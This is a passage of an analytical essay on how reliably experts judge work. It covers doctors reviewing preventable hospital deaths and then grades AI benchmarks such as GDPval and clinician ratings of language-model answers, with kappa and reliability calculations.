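These reliability figures became a public issue after the US Institute of Medicine published *To Err Is Human* in 1999. The report extrapolated from the New York study and the one in Utah and Colorado to estimate that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans in hospital each year. *How many deaths are due to medical error?* (2000) reviewed the institute's sources and could not confirm the estimate. It found that nobody had formally tested whether the judgments about preventability were reliable.

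Hayward and Hofer ran such a test in *Estimating hospital deaths due to medical errors* (2001). Fourteen internists wrote 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers had left out patients admitted only for comfort care and those with advanced cancer. For each death, the internists said how likely it was that optimal care would have prevented it, and whether the patient would then have lived at least three months in good cognitive health. *Errors in the report on medical errors?* (2001) gives the main results:

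| Conclusion about the death | Share of deaths |
|---|---|
| **At least possibly preventable** | Almost 25% |
| **Probably or definitely preventable** | 6% |
| **Patient would have lived three months or more in good cognitive health, after adjustment for reviewers' variability** | 0.5% |

The reliability of two reviewers' combined rating was 0.34, which implies about 0.2 for a single reviewer. The last figure in the table, roughly one patient per 10,000 admissions, allows for both short life expectancy and disagreement between reviewers. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues later re-analysed the same 383 reviews, adjusting only for disagreement, and estimated that an average reviewer would call fewer than 1% of the deaths probably or definitely preventable. This suggests that disagreement alone accounts for much of the fall.

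The adjustment lowers the count because most deaths are well below the 50% cut-off. If a typical reviewer would give a death a 15% chance of being preventable, an unusually harsh one may put it above 50%. The opposite mistake is much less common because few deaths belong above 50%. Among the British deaths in the 2016 study, the middle half of the ratings ran from 3% to 28% before adjustment and from 7% to 18% after.

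A yes-or-no cut-off can also undercount preventable deaths, as *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review* (Abel and Lyratzopoulos, 2015) illustrates. If each of 100 deaths had a 20% chance of being preventable, better care would have saved about 20 patients, but a 50% cut-off would count none. Taken literally, the internists' average rating of 12.4% would mean that about 12 deaths in 100 were preventable, while the adjusted count above the cut-off is less than one in 100.

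Neither figure is a reliable death toll. The sample included extra deaths among patients with drug toxicity or abnormal laboratory results, and some records had as many as 14 reviews while 49 had only one. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues warn that doctors' percentages may rank deaths roughly correctly without matching the real chances of survival. They therefore object to using the percentages to count deaths at all.

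### The dispute with the Institute of Medicine's defenders

The argument had begun a year earlier, when McDonald, Weiner and Hui wrote that the institute had exaggerated the number of deaths. *Journal Reviews* (2015) quotes them calling its report "hot and shrill". They argued that many of the patients were so ill that they would have died anyway, and estimated how many from the death rate among all patients with a warning sign.

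Lucian Leape, who had helped lead the New York study and served on the institute's committee, replied in 2000 with *Institute of Medicine Medical Error Figures Are Not Exaggerated*. He pointed out that death was itself one of the warning signs, so the comparison group included patients selected because they had died. If death had been the only sign, the group's death rate would have been 100%. Leape had also re-examined the deaths attributed to negligence and judged that error was a major factor in 86% of them. In the other 14%, the patient was already severely ill and the error made the difference between survival and death.

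Leape conceded that the doctors' judgments were opinions and that knowing the outcome could have inflated the count. But hospital records omit many errors, because staff conceal them or never notice them, and the count left out care outside hospitals. Leape also thought reviewers were unlikely to have found adverse events that did not exist. Leape therefore regarded the count as a minimum, but it is one only if false alarms are very rare.

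After the 2001 study, newspapers reported a new range of 5,000 to 15,000 deaths a year, according to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*. Leape (2001), in *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?*, objected that 111 deaths among veterans could not represent the country, and that 6% of them was about seven patients. Leape also suspected that the reviewers had heard the institute's figures and wanted to show that the problem was less serious. Leape argued that an error matters however long the patient had left to live, because hospitals study errors to protect the next patient.

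The objection about sample size is fair. The point about dying patients is a reason to investigate their care, but doesn't affect how many lives better care would have saved. Leape also argued that the 6% confirmed the New York study, which had found 8%. But both figures came from doctors' opinions with a similar cut-off, so the same errors could have inflated both. Hayward said in *Patient Safety Alert* that the study generally supported the view that there was a big problem, and asked only that people not oversimplify or sensationalise it.

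### Later estimates

Later researchers mostly reviewed deaths directly, instead of first looking for adverse events among all patients. Hogan and colleagues had doctors review 3,400 deaths, 100 from each of 34 English hospital trusts. The doctors saw some evidence of avoidability in 10.0% of the deaths and judged 3.6% more likely than not to have been avoidable. They saw at least strong evidence in 1.4% and judged four deaths definitely avoidable.

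The share above the 50% cut-off fell from 5.2% in 2009 to 3.0% in 2012/13. Care may have improved, but Hogan and colleagues list other possible reasons for the fall. The later patients seemed sicker, reviewers were more aware of orders not to resuscitate, the wording of the question had changed slightly, and doctors may have become more reluctant to criticise colleagues.

*Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients* (Rodwin, Bilan and colleagues, 2020) pooled eight studies covering 12,503 deaths and estimated that 3.1% were preventable. In American hospitals, that rate would mean about 22,000 preventable deaths a year, at most 7,150 of them among patients with more than three months to live. None of the eight studies was American, so the US figures depend on American hospitals being similar to those in Britain, Norway, Denmark, the Netherlands and Canada.

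The lower figures do not show that the newer reviewers were more accurate. Rodwin and colleagues say the accuracy of such judgments is unknown, because there is no better standard to check them against. Estimates also depend on which deaths researchers choose to study. In eight other studies that selected patients by diagnosis or circumstances, the share of deaths judged preventable ranged from 0.5% to 26.9%.

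### Why rare errors are hard to count

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 patient records contain a serious error, and that a reviewer flags 80% of the records with errors (the sensitivity) and passes 97% of the sound ones (the specificity). The reviewer flags 80 records with errors and 297 sound records. These 377 flagged records are 3.8% of the total, almost four times the true error rate, and only about one in five contains a serious error.

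Adding reviewers helps, but the result depends on how an organisation combines their verdicts. The table assumes that all reviewers are equally accurate and make independent mistakes.

| Rule for flagging a record | Real errors flagged (of 100) | Sound records flagged (of 9,900) | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One reviewer flags it** | 80 | 297 | 21% |
| **At least one of two flags it** | 96 | 585 | 14% |
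| **Both of two flag it** | 64 | 9 | 88% |
| **Two of three flag it** | 90 | 26 | 77% |

Requiring two reviewers to agree makes most flags correct but misses 36% of the real errors. A third reviewer recovers many of those and only has to read the 608 records where the first two disagree. Hogan and colleagues instead had reviewers discuss every possibly avoidable death with an expert. This can remove false alarms but can't recover errors in records the first reviewer did not flag.

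Two reviewers in this example agree on 94% of records with a kappa of 0.16, not far from the New York figures for negligence (93% and 0.24). Each flags 377 records, and about four fifths of those flags are wrong. Reviewers can therefore reach similar totals, like those that reassured Brennan and colleagues, while seriously overcounting.

The New York study reduced this problem by first screening records for warning signs. If a screen in the example kept a quarter of the records and 89 of the 100 real errors, about half of one reviewer's flags would be right instead of a fifth. The other 11 errors would never reach a reviewer.

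Researchers can correct a count if they know how accurate the reviewers are:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate is the share of error-free records that a reviewer flags. In the example, the formula gives (0.0377 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or 1%. But if researchers assumed a false-alarm rate of 2.5% instead of 3%, they would get 1.6%. Nobody can measure the false-alarm rate that precisely without a way to establish which records contain errors.

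Forster and colleagues estimated the accuracy of their 30 doctors from the pattern of agreement among them. They assumed that each case either was or wasn't an adverse event, and found the accuracy that best explained the votes. The average sensitivity was an estimated 64% and the specificity 83%. From this they calculated that three out of three reviewers must judge a case to be an adverse event before it is at least 95% certain to be one. That rule suits their cases, almost half of which were adverse events by the same estimate. If only 1% of cases were adverse events, three equally accurate doctors who all identified one would be right about 35% of the time. The method also counts a mistake as correct if most doctors make it.

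Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) simulated the effect on counts of preventable deaths. With three reviewers per death and a majority rule, the count was 50% to 100% higher than with a reliable measure, such as 50 reviewers per death. In the table above, the same rule overcounts by only 16%. The overcount is probably larger in real cases because care varies by degree, and many deaths are just short of the cut-off.

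Small numbers make comparisons between hospitals even harder. In 2015 the British government planned to rank hospitals by reviewing 2,000 deaths a year. Abel and Lyratzopoulos calculated that if 5% were preventable, the reviews would find about 100 such deaths a year across some 160 hospitals, or fewer than one per hospital.

### Discussion between reviewers

Hospitals often ask reviewers to talk through their differences. Hofer and colleagues tested whether this makes ratings more reliable in *Discussion between reviewers does not improve reliability of peer review of hospital quality* (2000). Thirteen doctors wrote 741 reviews of 95 records of patients who had suffered complications such as kidney failure or dangerous potassium levels. They first rated each record alone, then discussed it in pairs and rated it again. Several pairs reviewed the same records, so the researchers could compare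 ratings from doctors who had not spoken to each other.

| Reliability | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| **Care caused the complication, same pair** | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| **Care caused the complication, different pairs** | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| **Quality of care, same pair** | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| **Quality of care, different pairs** | 0.14 | 0.17 |

As in the mock grant panels, discussion made doctors agree more with the colleagues they talked to but hardly changed their agreement with anyone else. Partners agreed more than doctors from different pairs even before discussing a record, probably because they had learned each other's standards while discussing earlier records. A hospital that measured agreement only within pairs would greatly overestimate the reliability of its reviews.

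### Knowing the outcome

Reviewers can share a bias without ever meeting, such as judging care by its outcome. For *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney prepared two versions of each of 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong. The care was identical in both, but the patient suffered temporary harm in one and permanent harm in the other. Each of 112 anaesthetists judged only one version of a case. The share who called the care appropriate was about 30 percentage points lower when the harm was permanent.

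Requiring two reviewers to agree doesn't remove false alarms caused by a shared bias of this kind. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a third of each reviewer's false alarms come from bad outcomes that mislead both. Together they would then flag about 103 sound records rather than nine, and only 38% of their joint flags would be right, down from 88%. Kappa would rise, because the reviewers would agree more often.

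Reviewers who did not know the outcome would avoid the bias, but doctors who review only deaths always know it. Hogan and colleagues suggest comparing these records with those of patients who survived, which could show how often doctors find the same faults when the patient did not die.

### What structure adds

Training and review forms have not made these judgments highly reliable. Hogan and colleagues gave experienced doctors a day of training, written guidance and a structured form, and kappa was still 0.45. *Reliability of medical audit in quality assessment of medical care* reports values from 0.2 to 0.6 for structured reviews of heart patients' records, depending on the question and the patient's condition. By the Spearman–Brown formula, reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes five reviewers if a single reviewer's reliability is 0.45, and 12 if it is 0.25.

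Explicit criteria work best for events that are clearly recorded. In the New York study, for example, trained staff screened 30,000 records for the warning signs. When supervisors rechecked a sample, the first screening had caught 89% of the records that should have gone to the doctors. But the doctors found adverse events in only about 17% of the records they received. A hospital can use signs such as a long stay or a return to surgery to choose which records to review, but someone still has to decide whether the care was at fault.

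A fixed list also misses errors that its designers did not foresee. Forster and colleagues argue that explicit criteria are impossible for most kinds of adverse event, because patients, treatments and outcomes combine in too many ways. Failures to diagnose are especially hard to define with such criteria, and the doctors in Localio's study agreed least about them. A hospital that counted only what explicit criteria can capture might get very consistent figures but miss some of its worst mistakes.

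Applying both methods to the same deaths would test them directly. *A randomized controlled trial to assess the best method*, the plan for the trial mentioned earlier, proposed to do this with both doctors and nurses. The trial would compare how many adverse events each method detected as well as how far reviewers agreed, so a method could not score better merely because its reviewers ignored difficult cases.

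Recent studies of diagnostic error still combine structured forms with reviewers' opinions. In Dalal (2024), reviewers used a form to rate a set of items about the whole hospital stay and determine how likely a diagnostic error was. Practical Reviews describes a study at 29 American academic hospitals in which two trained clinicians reviewed each of 2,428 records using a similar form and a checklist. All the patients had died or moved to intensive care after their second day in hospital, so the reviewers knew that each case had gone badly.

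Manaseki-Holland and colleagues propose that reviewers rate the quality of care instead of estimating whether a patient could have survived. Hospitals could not use these ratings to count avoidable deaths, but with enough reviewers they could compare the quality of care between hospitals and over time.

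## What these records predict for AI grading, tested on GDPval

Studies of peer review, essay marking and chart review report agreement in many ways, and only some of their figures measure the same thing. The main results are:

| Field | What was judged | Statistic | One rater or several | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Conferences** | NeurIPS papers, scores | Reliability | One reviewer | 0.26–0.32 |
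| **Conferences** | NeurIPS papers, average scores (2021) | Correlation | Three or four reviewers | 0.59 |
| **Conferences** | NeurIPS papers, decisions | Kappa | Whole committee | 0.33–0.34 |
| **Journals** | Articles in 48 studies | Reliability | One reviewer | 0.34 |
| **Grants** | NIH proposals, full range | ICC | One reviewer | 0.34 |
| **Grants** | NIH proposals, full range | ICC | Three reviewers | 0.61 |
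| **Grants** | NIH proposals, all eventually funded | ICC | One reviewer | 0.08 |
| **Essays** | Student papers, graded freely (1961) | Correlation | One reader | 0.31 |
| **Essays** | Physics essays, no sample essays | Reliability | One marker | 0.04 |
| **Exams** | Answers worth about six marks | Exact agreement | One marker | 46–75% |
| **Patient records** | Harm from care, 30 doctors | Kappa | One doctor | 0.26 |
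| **Patient records** | Harm from care, New York | Kappa | Two doctors | 0.61 |
| **Patient records** | Preventable deaths | ICC | One doctor | 0.23–0.27 |

The figures for one rater's scores are comparable where the works varied widely in quality. The figures for conference, journal and NIH reviewers, the readers of 1961 and the doctors judging preventable deaths all fall between 0.23 and 0.34, although these raters judged very different things. The two lowest figures, for funded NIH proposals and physics essays, come from works that were probably close in quality.

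Reliability for scores is not comparable with kappa for verdicts. At NeurIPS in 2021, the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.59, but kappa for their decisions was 0.34. This is partly because a yes-or-no decision separates two papers on either side of the cut-off even if their scores are nearly the same. Comparing the exam figures with either measure would require knowing how often markers gave each mark.

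### Five predictions

If experts who grade AI work behave like these other raters, five things should follow:

1. One expert's verdict, without training or a rubric, will have low to moderate reliability. Most of the full-range figures for one rater are between 0.2 and 0.4. If opinions follow a bell curve, two such experts will agree on which of two randomly chosen works is better 56% to 63% of the time. Conference reviewers managed 61%.
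2. Agreement will fall as the works get closer in quality, as it did among NIH proposals that had all eventually won funding.
3. An average over many tasks will be much steadier than a verdict on one task, because graders' independent errors cancel out. Biases that graders share will remain.
4. Counts of rare serious errors will be inaccurate, and usually too high, because a few false alarms among many sound answers can outnumber the real errors.
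5. Graders who have been trained and given a rubric will agree more, as exam markers do, though training alone may achieve little.

### How GDPval's experts graded

Patwardhan and colleagues tested seven models on 220 of GDPval's 1,320 tasks. In each comparison, an expert from the relevant occupation saw the request, any reference files and two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a human professional. The expert chose the better piece or called a tie, and explained the choice in writing. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. For each model, that makes 1,980 comparisons, nine per task, and about 2,000 hours of grading.

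The experts could sometimes guess which piece came from a model. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The researchers removed model names from the files but left the style and content alone.

To measure agreement, they gave each verdict a score (H) of 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. For any two graders of the same piece of work:

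agreement = 1 − |H1 − H2|

A pair of graders scores 1 if they choose the same side, 0 if they choose opposite sides, and 0.5 if one calls a tie and the other has a preference. If two graders prefer the model and a third calls a tie, the three pairs score 1, 0.5 and 0.5, an average of 0.67. The average over all the graded work was 70.8%, which is not exactly the share of identical verdicts because it includes the half marks.

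### Correcting the figure for chance

Patwardhan and colleagues did not correct this figure for chance. They considered kappa and similar measures less suitable because the verdicts are ordered, with a tie falling between the two preferences. But a weighted kappa can handle ordered verdicts, as quadratic weighted kappa does for essay scores. The version that matches GDPval's formula weights each disagreement by its size instead of its square.

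The correction requires the share of verdicts that favour the human (p0), call a tie (p½) and favour the model (p1). If two graders gave verdicts in these proportions at random, their average disagreement would be:

expected disagreement = 2·p0·p1 + p½(p0 + p1)

The first term counts opposite preferences as full disagreements, and the second counts a tie paired with a preference as half a disagreement. In an invented example with 50% human wins, 10% ties and 40% model wins, the expected disagreement is 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.49, so chance agreement is 51%. The chance-corrected agreement is then (0.708 − 0.51) / 0.49, or 0.40.

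Real shares are available from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), which gives clear wins separately from wins and ties combined. The table applies the same 70.8% agreement to each set of shares:

| Shares used | Human wins | Ties | Model wins | Chance agreement | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Invented, fairly even** | 50% | 10% | 40% | 51% | 0.40 |
| **GPT‑5** | 61.2% | 3.3% | 35.5% | 53% | 0.37 |
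| **GPT‑5.2 Thinking** | 29.1% | 21.1% | 49.8% | 54% | 0.36 |
| **GPT‑5.2 Pro** | 25.9% | 14.1% | 60.0% | 57% | 0.32 |
| **Invented, very uneven** | 85% | 5% | 10% | 78% | −0.34 |

Only the GPT‑5 row describes a model in the original study. The rows for GPT‑5.2 show what the correction would be if graders still agreed 70.8% of the time. For most plausible shares, the corrected figure is between 0.3 and 0.4, but when one side wins nearly every comparison, 70.8% agreement would be worse than chance.

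A check on failed answers gives a similar result. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to re-rate GPT‑5 work that had lost to the human's, and the new expert preferred the model in about 23% of these ratings. If the new verdicts were unrelated to the first ones, the new experts would have preferred the model at its usual rate of 35.5%. The actual figure is 35% lower than that, which corresponds to a corrected agreement of 0.35. However, the form offered "disagree with original expert grader" as an option, so the new experts knew the first verdict and may have been less willing to reverse it.

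### Why agreement was higher for weaker models

Patwardhan and colleagues found that graders agreed most about the least capable models. They explain that these models' work is easier to tell apart from an expert's and less likely to win. This fits the prediction that agreement falls as two pieces of work get closer in quality. But agreement also rises whenever most verdicts go the same way, even if graders are no better at judging individual answers.

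The table shows how large this effect could be if a single grader's underlying opinion has a reliability of 0.45 for every model and opinions follow a bell curve. It uses the models' reported win shares and ignores ties, except that Claude's share counts ties as wins.

| Model | Model wins | Chance agreement | Calculated agreement | Calculated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT‑4o** | 12.5% | 78% | 83% | 0.23 |
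| **o4-mini** | 29.1% | 59% | 70% | 0.28 |
| **o3** | 35.2% | 54% | 68% | 0.29 |
| **GPT‑5** | 39.0% | 52% | 66% | 0.29 |
| **Claude Opus 4.1** | 47.6% | 50% | 65% | 0.30 |

Agreement rises from 65% for the strongest model to 83% for the weakest, while kappa falls. The graders are equally reliable throughout, so the higher agreement on weaker models doesn't show that they were better at telling those models' good answers from their bad ones.

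However, kappa may correct too much here. A grader guessing between two unlabelled pieces would choose the human's about half the time, so GPT‑4o could lose seven out of every eight comparisons only because graders noticed something that set its work apart. In most cases they probably noticed lower quality, since weaker models more often left out requested files or used the wrong format. But graders who recognised and disliked an AI style would also have agreed with one another. Kappa excludes all of this shared judgment and measures only whether graders agree on which of a model's answers beat the human's.

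A reliability of 0.45 gives an average agreement of about 70% for the five models, close to the actual 70.8%. The 0.45 is only a rough estimate for one grader, because the actual average also covers Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. It is slightly above the 0.2 to 0.4 that the older fields suggest for one untrained rater. GDPval's graders had some advantages over conference reviewers, since they compared two answers to the same request, some answers had obvious faults, and Patwardhan and colleagues gave them some training. Even so, their estimated reliability is much closer to that of ordinary peer review than to that of a test with an answer key.

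A second benchmark shows the same problem with lopsided verdicts. In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), AI agents attempted 240 real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and video games. Three graders decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept each result as at least as good as the freelancer's work. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. Graders agreed 94.4% of the time, which the researchers call high reliability.

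But graders who rejected nearly everything at random would also agree that often. If 94.4% is the average agreement between pairs of graders, and the published pass rates come directly from the votes, kappa must be between about 0.14 and 0.36, depending on how many passes were unanimous.

Mazeika and colleagues also had graders compare two agents' work on the same project, with the option of calling them equal. Both pieces had usually failed, so they were probably closer in quality than a failed attempt and a professional's work. Graders agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance if all three answers were equally common. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.36, no lower than the range for the accept-or-reject verdicts, so the fall from 94.4% to 56.9% may not show that close comparisons are harder.

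Measured agreement also depends on how a benchmark counts ties. Graders chose opposite agents only 5.9% of the time, so in most disagreements one grader preferred an agent and the other called a tie. Under GDPval's formula, agreement on these comparisons would be about 75%, higher than GDPval's own 70.8%.

Mazeika and colleagues expect graders to agree less often on whether to accept AI work as it becomes more complex. Agreement would probably fall even if the work were no harder to judge. With a kappa of 0.36 and a pass rate of 20%, graders would agree about 80% of the time. A better test of whether close comparisons are harder would use a separate panel to sort pairs into those with large and small differences in quality. The same graders would then compare the pairs in both groups, and agreement corrected for chance would be reported for each group.

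### Averages and single verdicts

GDPval's overall scores are far more dependable than its individual verdicts. If the corrected agreement of 0.37 is right, disagreement between graders gives a single verdict on GPT‑5 a standard error of about 38 percentage points. Averaging three graders' verdicts on the same answer reduces this to 22 points, and averaging all 1,980 verdicts reduces it to less than one point if graders' errors are independent.

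The choice of tasks also adds uncertainty, because GPT‑5 might have scored higher or lower on a different set of 220. With this uncertainty included, the standard error of its overall score is roughly 1.4 to 2.1 points. It is closer to 2.1 if the model's three attempts at a task usually succeed or fail together.

Scores for single occupations are much less certain. With five tasks per occupation, each model has only 45 verdicts in each one, and the standard error is about 9 to 14 points. A model that appears 20 points better at accounting than at nursing may be equally good at both. The uncertainty is even larger if a few graders made most of the comparisons in an occupation, because their personal tastes would not average out.

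These calculations support the prediction about averages, but GDPval did not test it directly. A direct test would compare the scores of two separate panels that graded the same work, as NeurIPS did with its committees. Even that comparison would not reveal a bias that both panels shared.

### Rare events

GDPval gives little evidence on whether experts count rare serious errors correctly. In the second look at GPT‑5's failures, experts rated about 3% as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a mistaken diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. GDPval does not report how often two experts agreed on that label.

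Small errors by the experts would change this figure a lot. Suppose they recognise 80% of truly catastrophic answers. The true rate among failures would then be 3.8% if they never wrongly called other failures catastrophic, 2.5% if they did so for 1% of them, and 1.3% if they did so for 2%. The experts also examined only answers that had lost, so the count would have missed any answer with a dangerous mistake that won its comparison, which could have happened if it was better formatted.

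The freelance benchmark is a better test of the same arithmetic because passes were rare and each project had three votes. Across its six agents, an average of 1.75% of results passed. Pairs of graders disagreed 5.6% of the time, so another 6.7% to 8.4% of results must have received exactly one vote in favour. A single grader would therefore have passed 3.4% to 4.6% of results, about two to two and a half times the published rate.

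If the majority was usually right, this supports the prediction that a single rater tends to overcount rare events. We can't tell from the votes alone whether the majority was right, since a lone grader may have recognised good work that the other two misjudged. Mazeika and colleagues audited all the results marked as successful when they estimated how much money AI could save. That audit could correct wrong passes but not wrong rejections.

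### Training and rubrics

GDPval also can't show whether training and rubrics raise agreement, because it had no untrained group and its human graders did not use a rubric. Experts wrote rubrics only for an automated grader based on GPT‑5. This grader agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, about five percentage points less than the experts agreed with one another. Correcting for chance agreement, using GPT‑5's shares of wins and ties, gives 0.26 for the automated grader and 0.37 for the experts, a larger gap than in the raw percentages. The comparison is weak evidence about rubrics, because the two kinds of grader differed in much more than whether they had one.

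For the freelance projects, Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics in early tests, then dropped them in favor of overall judgment. Work could meet the listed criteria and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. An essay rubric that scores form but not ideas has the same problem. The researchers did not report whether rubrics had increased agreement.

### Where GDPval stands in late 2026

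When GDPval appeared in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6% wins or ties against human professionals. That December, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT‑5.2 Thinking and 74.1% for GPT‑5.2 Pro, as judged by human experts. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT‑5.5, 83.0% for GPT‑5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI did not say whether people graded that round.

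Part of the rise comes from ties, which increased from 3% of comparisons for GPT‑5 to 21% for GPT‑5.2 Thinking. If only clear wins count, GPT‑5.2 Thinking beat the professionals 49.8% of the time. The research group Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard reports results both with and without ties. If OpenAI used as many comparisons as in 2025, the 1.9-point gap between GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.4 is about the size of its standard error, so gaps this small between top models don't reliably show which is better.

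OpenAI has since given GDPval less prominence. It reported no GDPval result for GPT‑6 Astra, according to an EconoTimes article of October 2026. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), which introduces a newer benchmark, argues that choosing tasks by their share of the economy is a mistake, because AI revenue will first come from fields such as chip design, law and biology. The best model scores 12% on the new benchmark.

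If people still grade GDPval, they should now agree more often than in 2025, because most verdicts favour the model. With a win rate of 84.9%, no ties and the same reliability of 0.45, graders would agree about 81% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues suggested that stronger models' work could eventually replace human work as the baseline. The comparisons would then be close again, and agreement would fall back to about 65% even if graders were just as reliable.

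## Clinicians and scientists scoring AI answers

GDPval's experts chose the better of two pieces of work, so readers have to infer a single expert's reliability from how often the experts agreed. Several studies from 2026 had clinicians or scientists judge each answer separately and published the reliability or kappa, which ranged from 0.09 to about 0.76 for a single rater.

### How much of the agreement was about who wrote the answer

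In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system based on GPT-5.1 that explains glucose-sensor readings to people with diabetes. Six senior UK diabetes clinicians wrote answers to 144 questions about 12 invented patients with real sensor readings, and the system answered the same questions. Three clinicians then rated each of the 288 answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities. The raters did not know who had written each answer, and none rated their own.

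One clinician's overall score had a reliability of 0.272, and the mean of three had 0.529. The Spearman–Brown formula for averaged scores gives the same value:

R = (3 × 0.272) / (1 + 2 × 0.272) = 0.816 / 1.544 = 0.529

A reliability of 0.272 is typical of one expert in the older fields. However, most of the agreement seems to come from clinicians scoring the system's answers higher than those written by clinicians, rather than from agreement about individual answers. The system's answers averaged 4.37 and the clinicians' 3.58. That gap adds about 0.16 to the variance of the scores (half the gap, squared), and the total variance is about 0.72 if the published standard deviations describe single ratings. The gap alone would therefore produce a reliability of about 0.22. Within the system's answers, a single clinician's reliability was 0.154, and within the clinicians' answers it was 0.045.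 The difference between the two could be due to chance.

The same calculation for each quality suggests why clinicians agreed more about some than others:

| Quality | AI system's lead (points) | Single-rater reliability | Reliability of three-rater mean | Reliability from the lead alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Empathy** | 1.06 | 0.324 | 0.590 | 0.24 |
| **Actionability** | 0.99 | 0.324 | 0.590 | 0.22 |
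| **Personalisation** | 0.87 | 0.219 | 0.457 | 0.17 |
| **Clarity** | 0.71 | 0.214 | 0.449 | 0.14 |
| **Guideline adherence** | 0.50 | 0.102 | 0.254 | 0.08 |
| **Clinical accuracy** | 0.56 | 0.087 | 0.223 | 0.10 |

Clinical accuracy had the lowest reliability, 0.087 for a single clinician, and the system's lead is large enough to account for all of that reliability. Reaching 0.75 would take 32 clinicians per answer.

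The clinicians could often tell who had written an answer. When they made a definite guess, they were right 87.5% of the time. The system's answers averaged 211 words, compared with 73 for the clinicians' answers. Guo and colleagues found no sign that length explained the higher scores, but they acknowledge that recognisable style may have influenced the ratings. If so, part of the agreement reflects a shared reaction to that style.

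Clinicians raised major safety concerns in three of the 432 ratings for each source. Three clinicians rated each answer, so the three concerns could mean that all three thought the same answer was dangerous, or that three different answers each worried only one clinician. Of the 23 flagged ratings with a written comment, 15 concerned the National Health Service's weight criteria for one class of diabetes drugs. Clinicians trained in another health system might not have flagged those answers.

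### Disagreement of principle

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 answers from four language models to invented messages about mental health problems. They used a 5-point scale with written descriptions for each of eight factors, and spent 90 minutes beforehand discussing the scales and practising on sample answers.

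Every factor had a single-rater reliability below 0.40, which the researchers call poor. Values ranged from 0.295 for active listening down to 0.087 for boundaries and disclaimers, which covers how clearly an answer states the limits of what an AI can do. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised these values to 0.556 and 0.223.

Disagreement was largest on some of the most dangerous subjects. Ratings differed from an answer's mean by an average of 0.60 points when the risk was reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and by 0.57 points for self-harm. The smallest average difference, 0.46 points, was for answers about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only 0.14 points. It also doesn't show that reliability was lower for suicide, because scores can be close together and still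 have low reliability, as they did at the Norwegian funder Dam.

In interviews after the rating, the psychiatrists described different clinical priorities. Psychiatrist A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and regarded a safe but cold answer as a failure if it made the person close the chat. Psychiatrist C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which the AI cannot know. When scoring boundaries, C gave high marks only if the answer explicitly said it came from an AI, not a professional, while A was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

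The scores closely match this difference. On boundaries, C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, while A gave scores of 3, 4 and 5. Krippendorff's alpha for this factor was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as structured disagreement worse than chance. But alpha can be negative even when raters don't rank answers in opposite orders. If one rater gave every answer a 4 and another gave every answer a 2, alpha would be close to −1, although neither had ranked the answers. Jafari and colleagues also point out that C gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that A had given a 4, but C gave a 2 to 92% of all answers, so C's score hardly depended on A's.

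Averaging works when raters make independent errors around the same standard, but it can't resolve a disagreement about which standard to use. If psychiatrists who share A's view give an answer a 4 and those who share C's view give it a 2, a panel of ten people like A and five like C would average 3.33. With the numbers reversed, the average would be 2.67, so whoever recruits the panel has a large influence on the score. A larger panel with the same mix would give a steadier average, but only because it measures the mix of opinions more precisely.

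For this reason, Jafari and colleagues call averaging a policy choice. Strict boundaries may stop people from relying too much on an AI, but may also drive away people with no other support. Looser boundaries may keep people talking but leave them confused about the AI's role. An average score of 3 matches neither policy.

The researchers doubt that more discussion would help, because one psychiatrist would have to abandon a defensible clinical view. In B's words, "There's no blood test for a good response." This argument applies better to whether an answer should carry a disclaimer saying it comes from an AI than to whether it has one. If the form asked separately whether the disclaimer was present, the psychiatrists could probably agree on that and still disagree about whether it should be there.

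The evidence for principled disagreement is strongest on boundaries, where C stated a definite rule and the scores fit it. Only one rater represented each approach, so the study cannot distinguish a school of thought from one person's habits. Nobody rated the same answer twice, so some of the disagreement could be inconsistency. The paper describes 5 as the best score on every factor, so C's high scores for harm would mean that C considered the answers less harmful than the other raters did, but the paper cites those scores as evidence of a coherent, demanding outlook.

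### A wider spread of quality among AI answers

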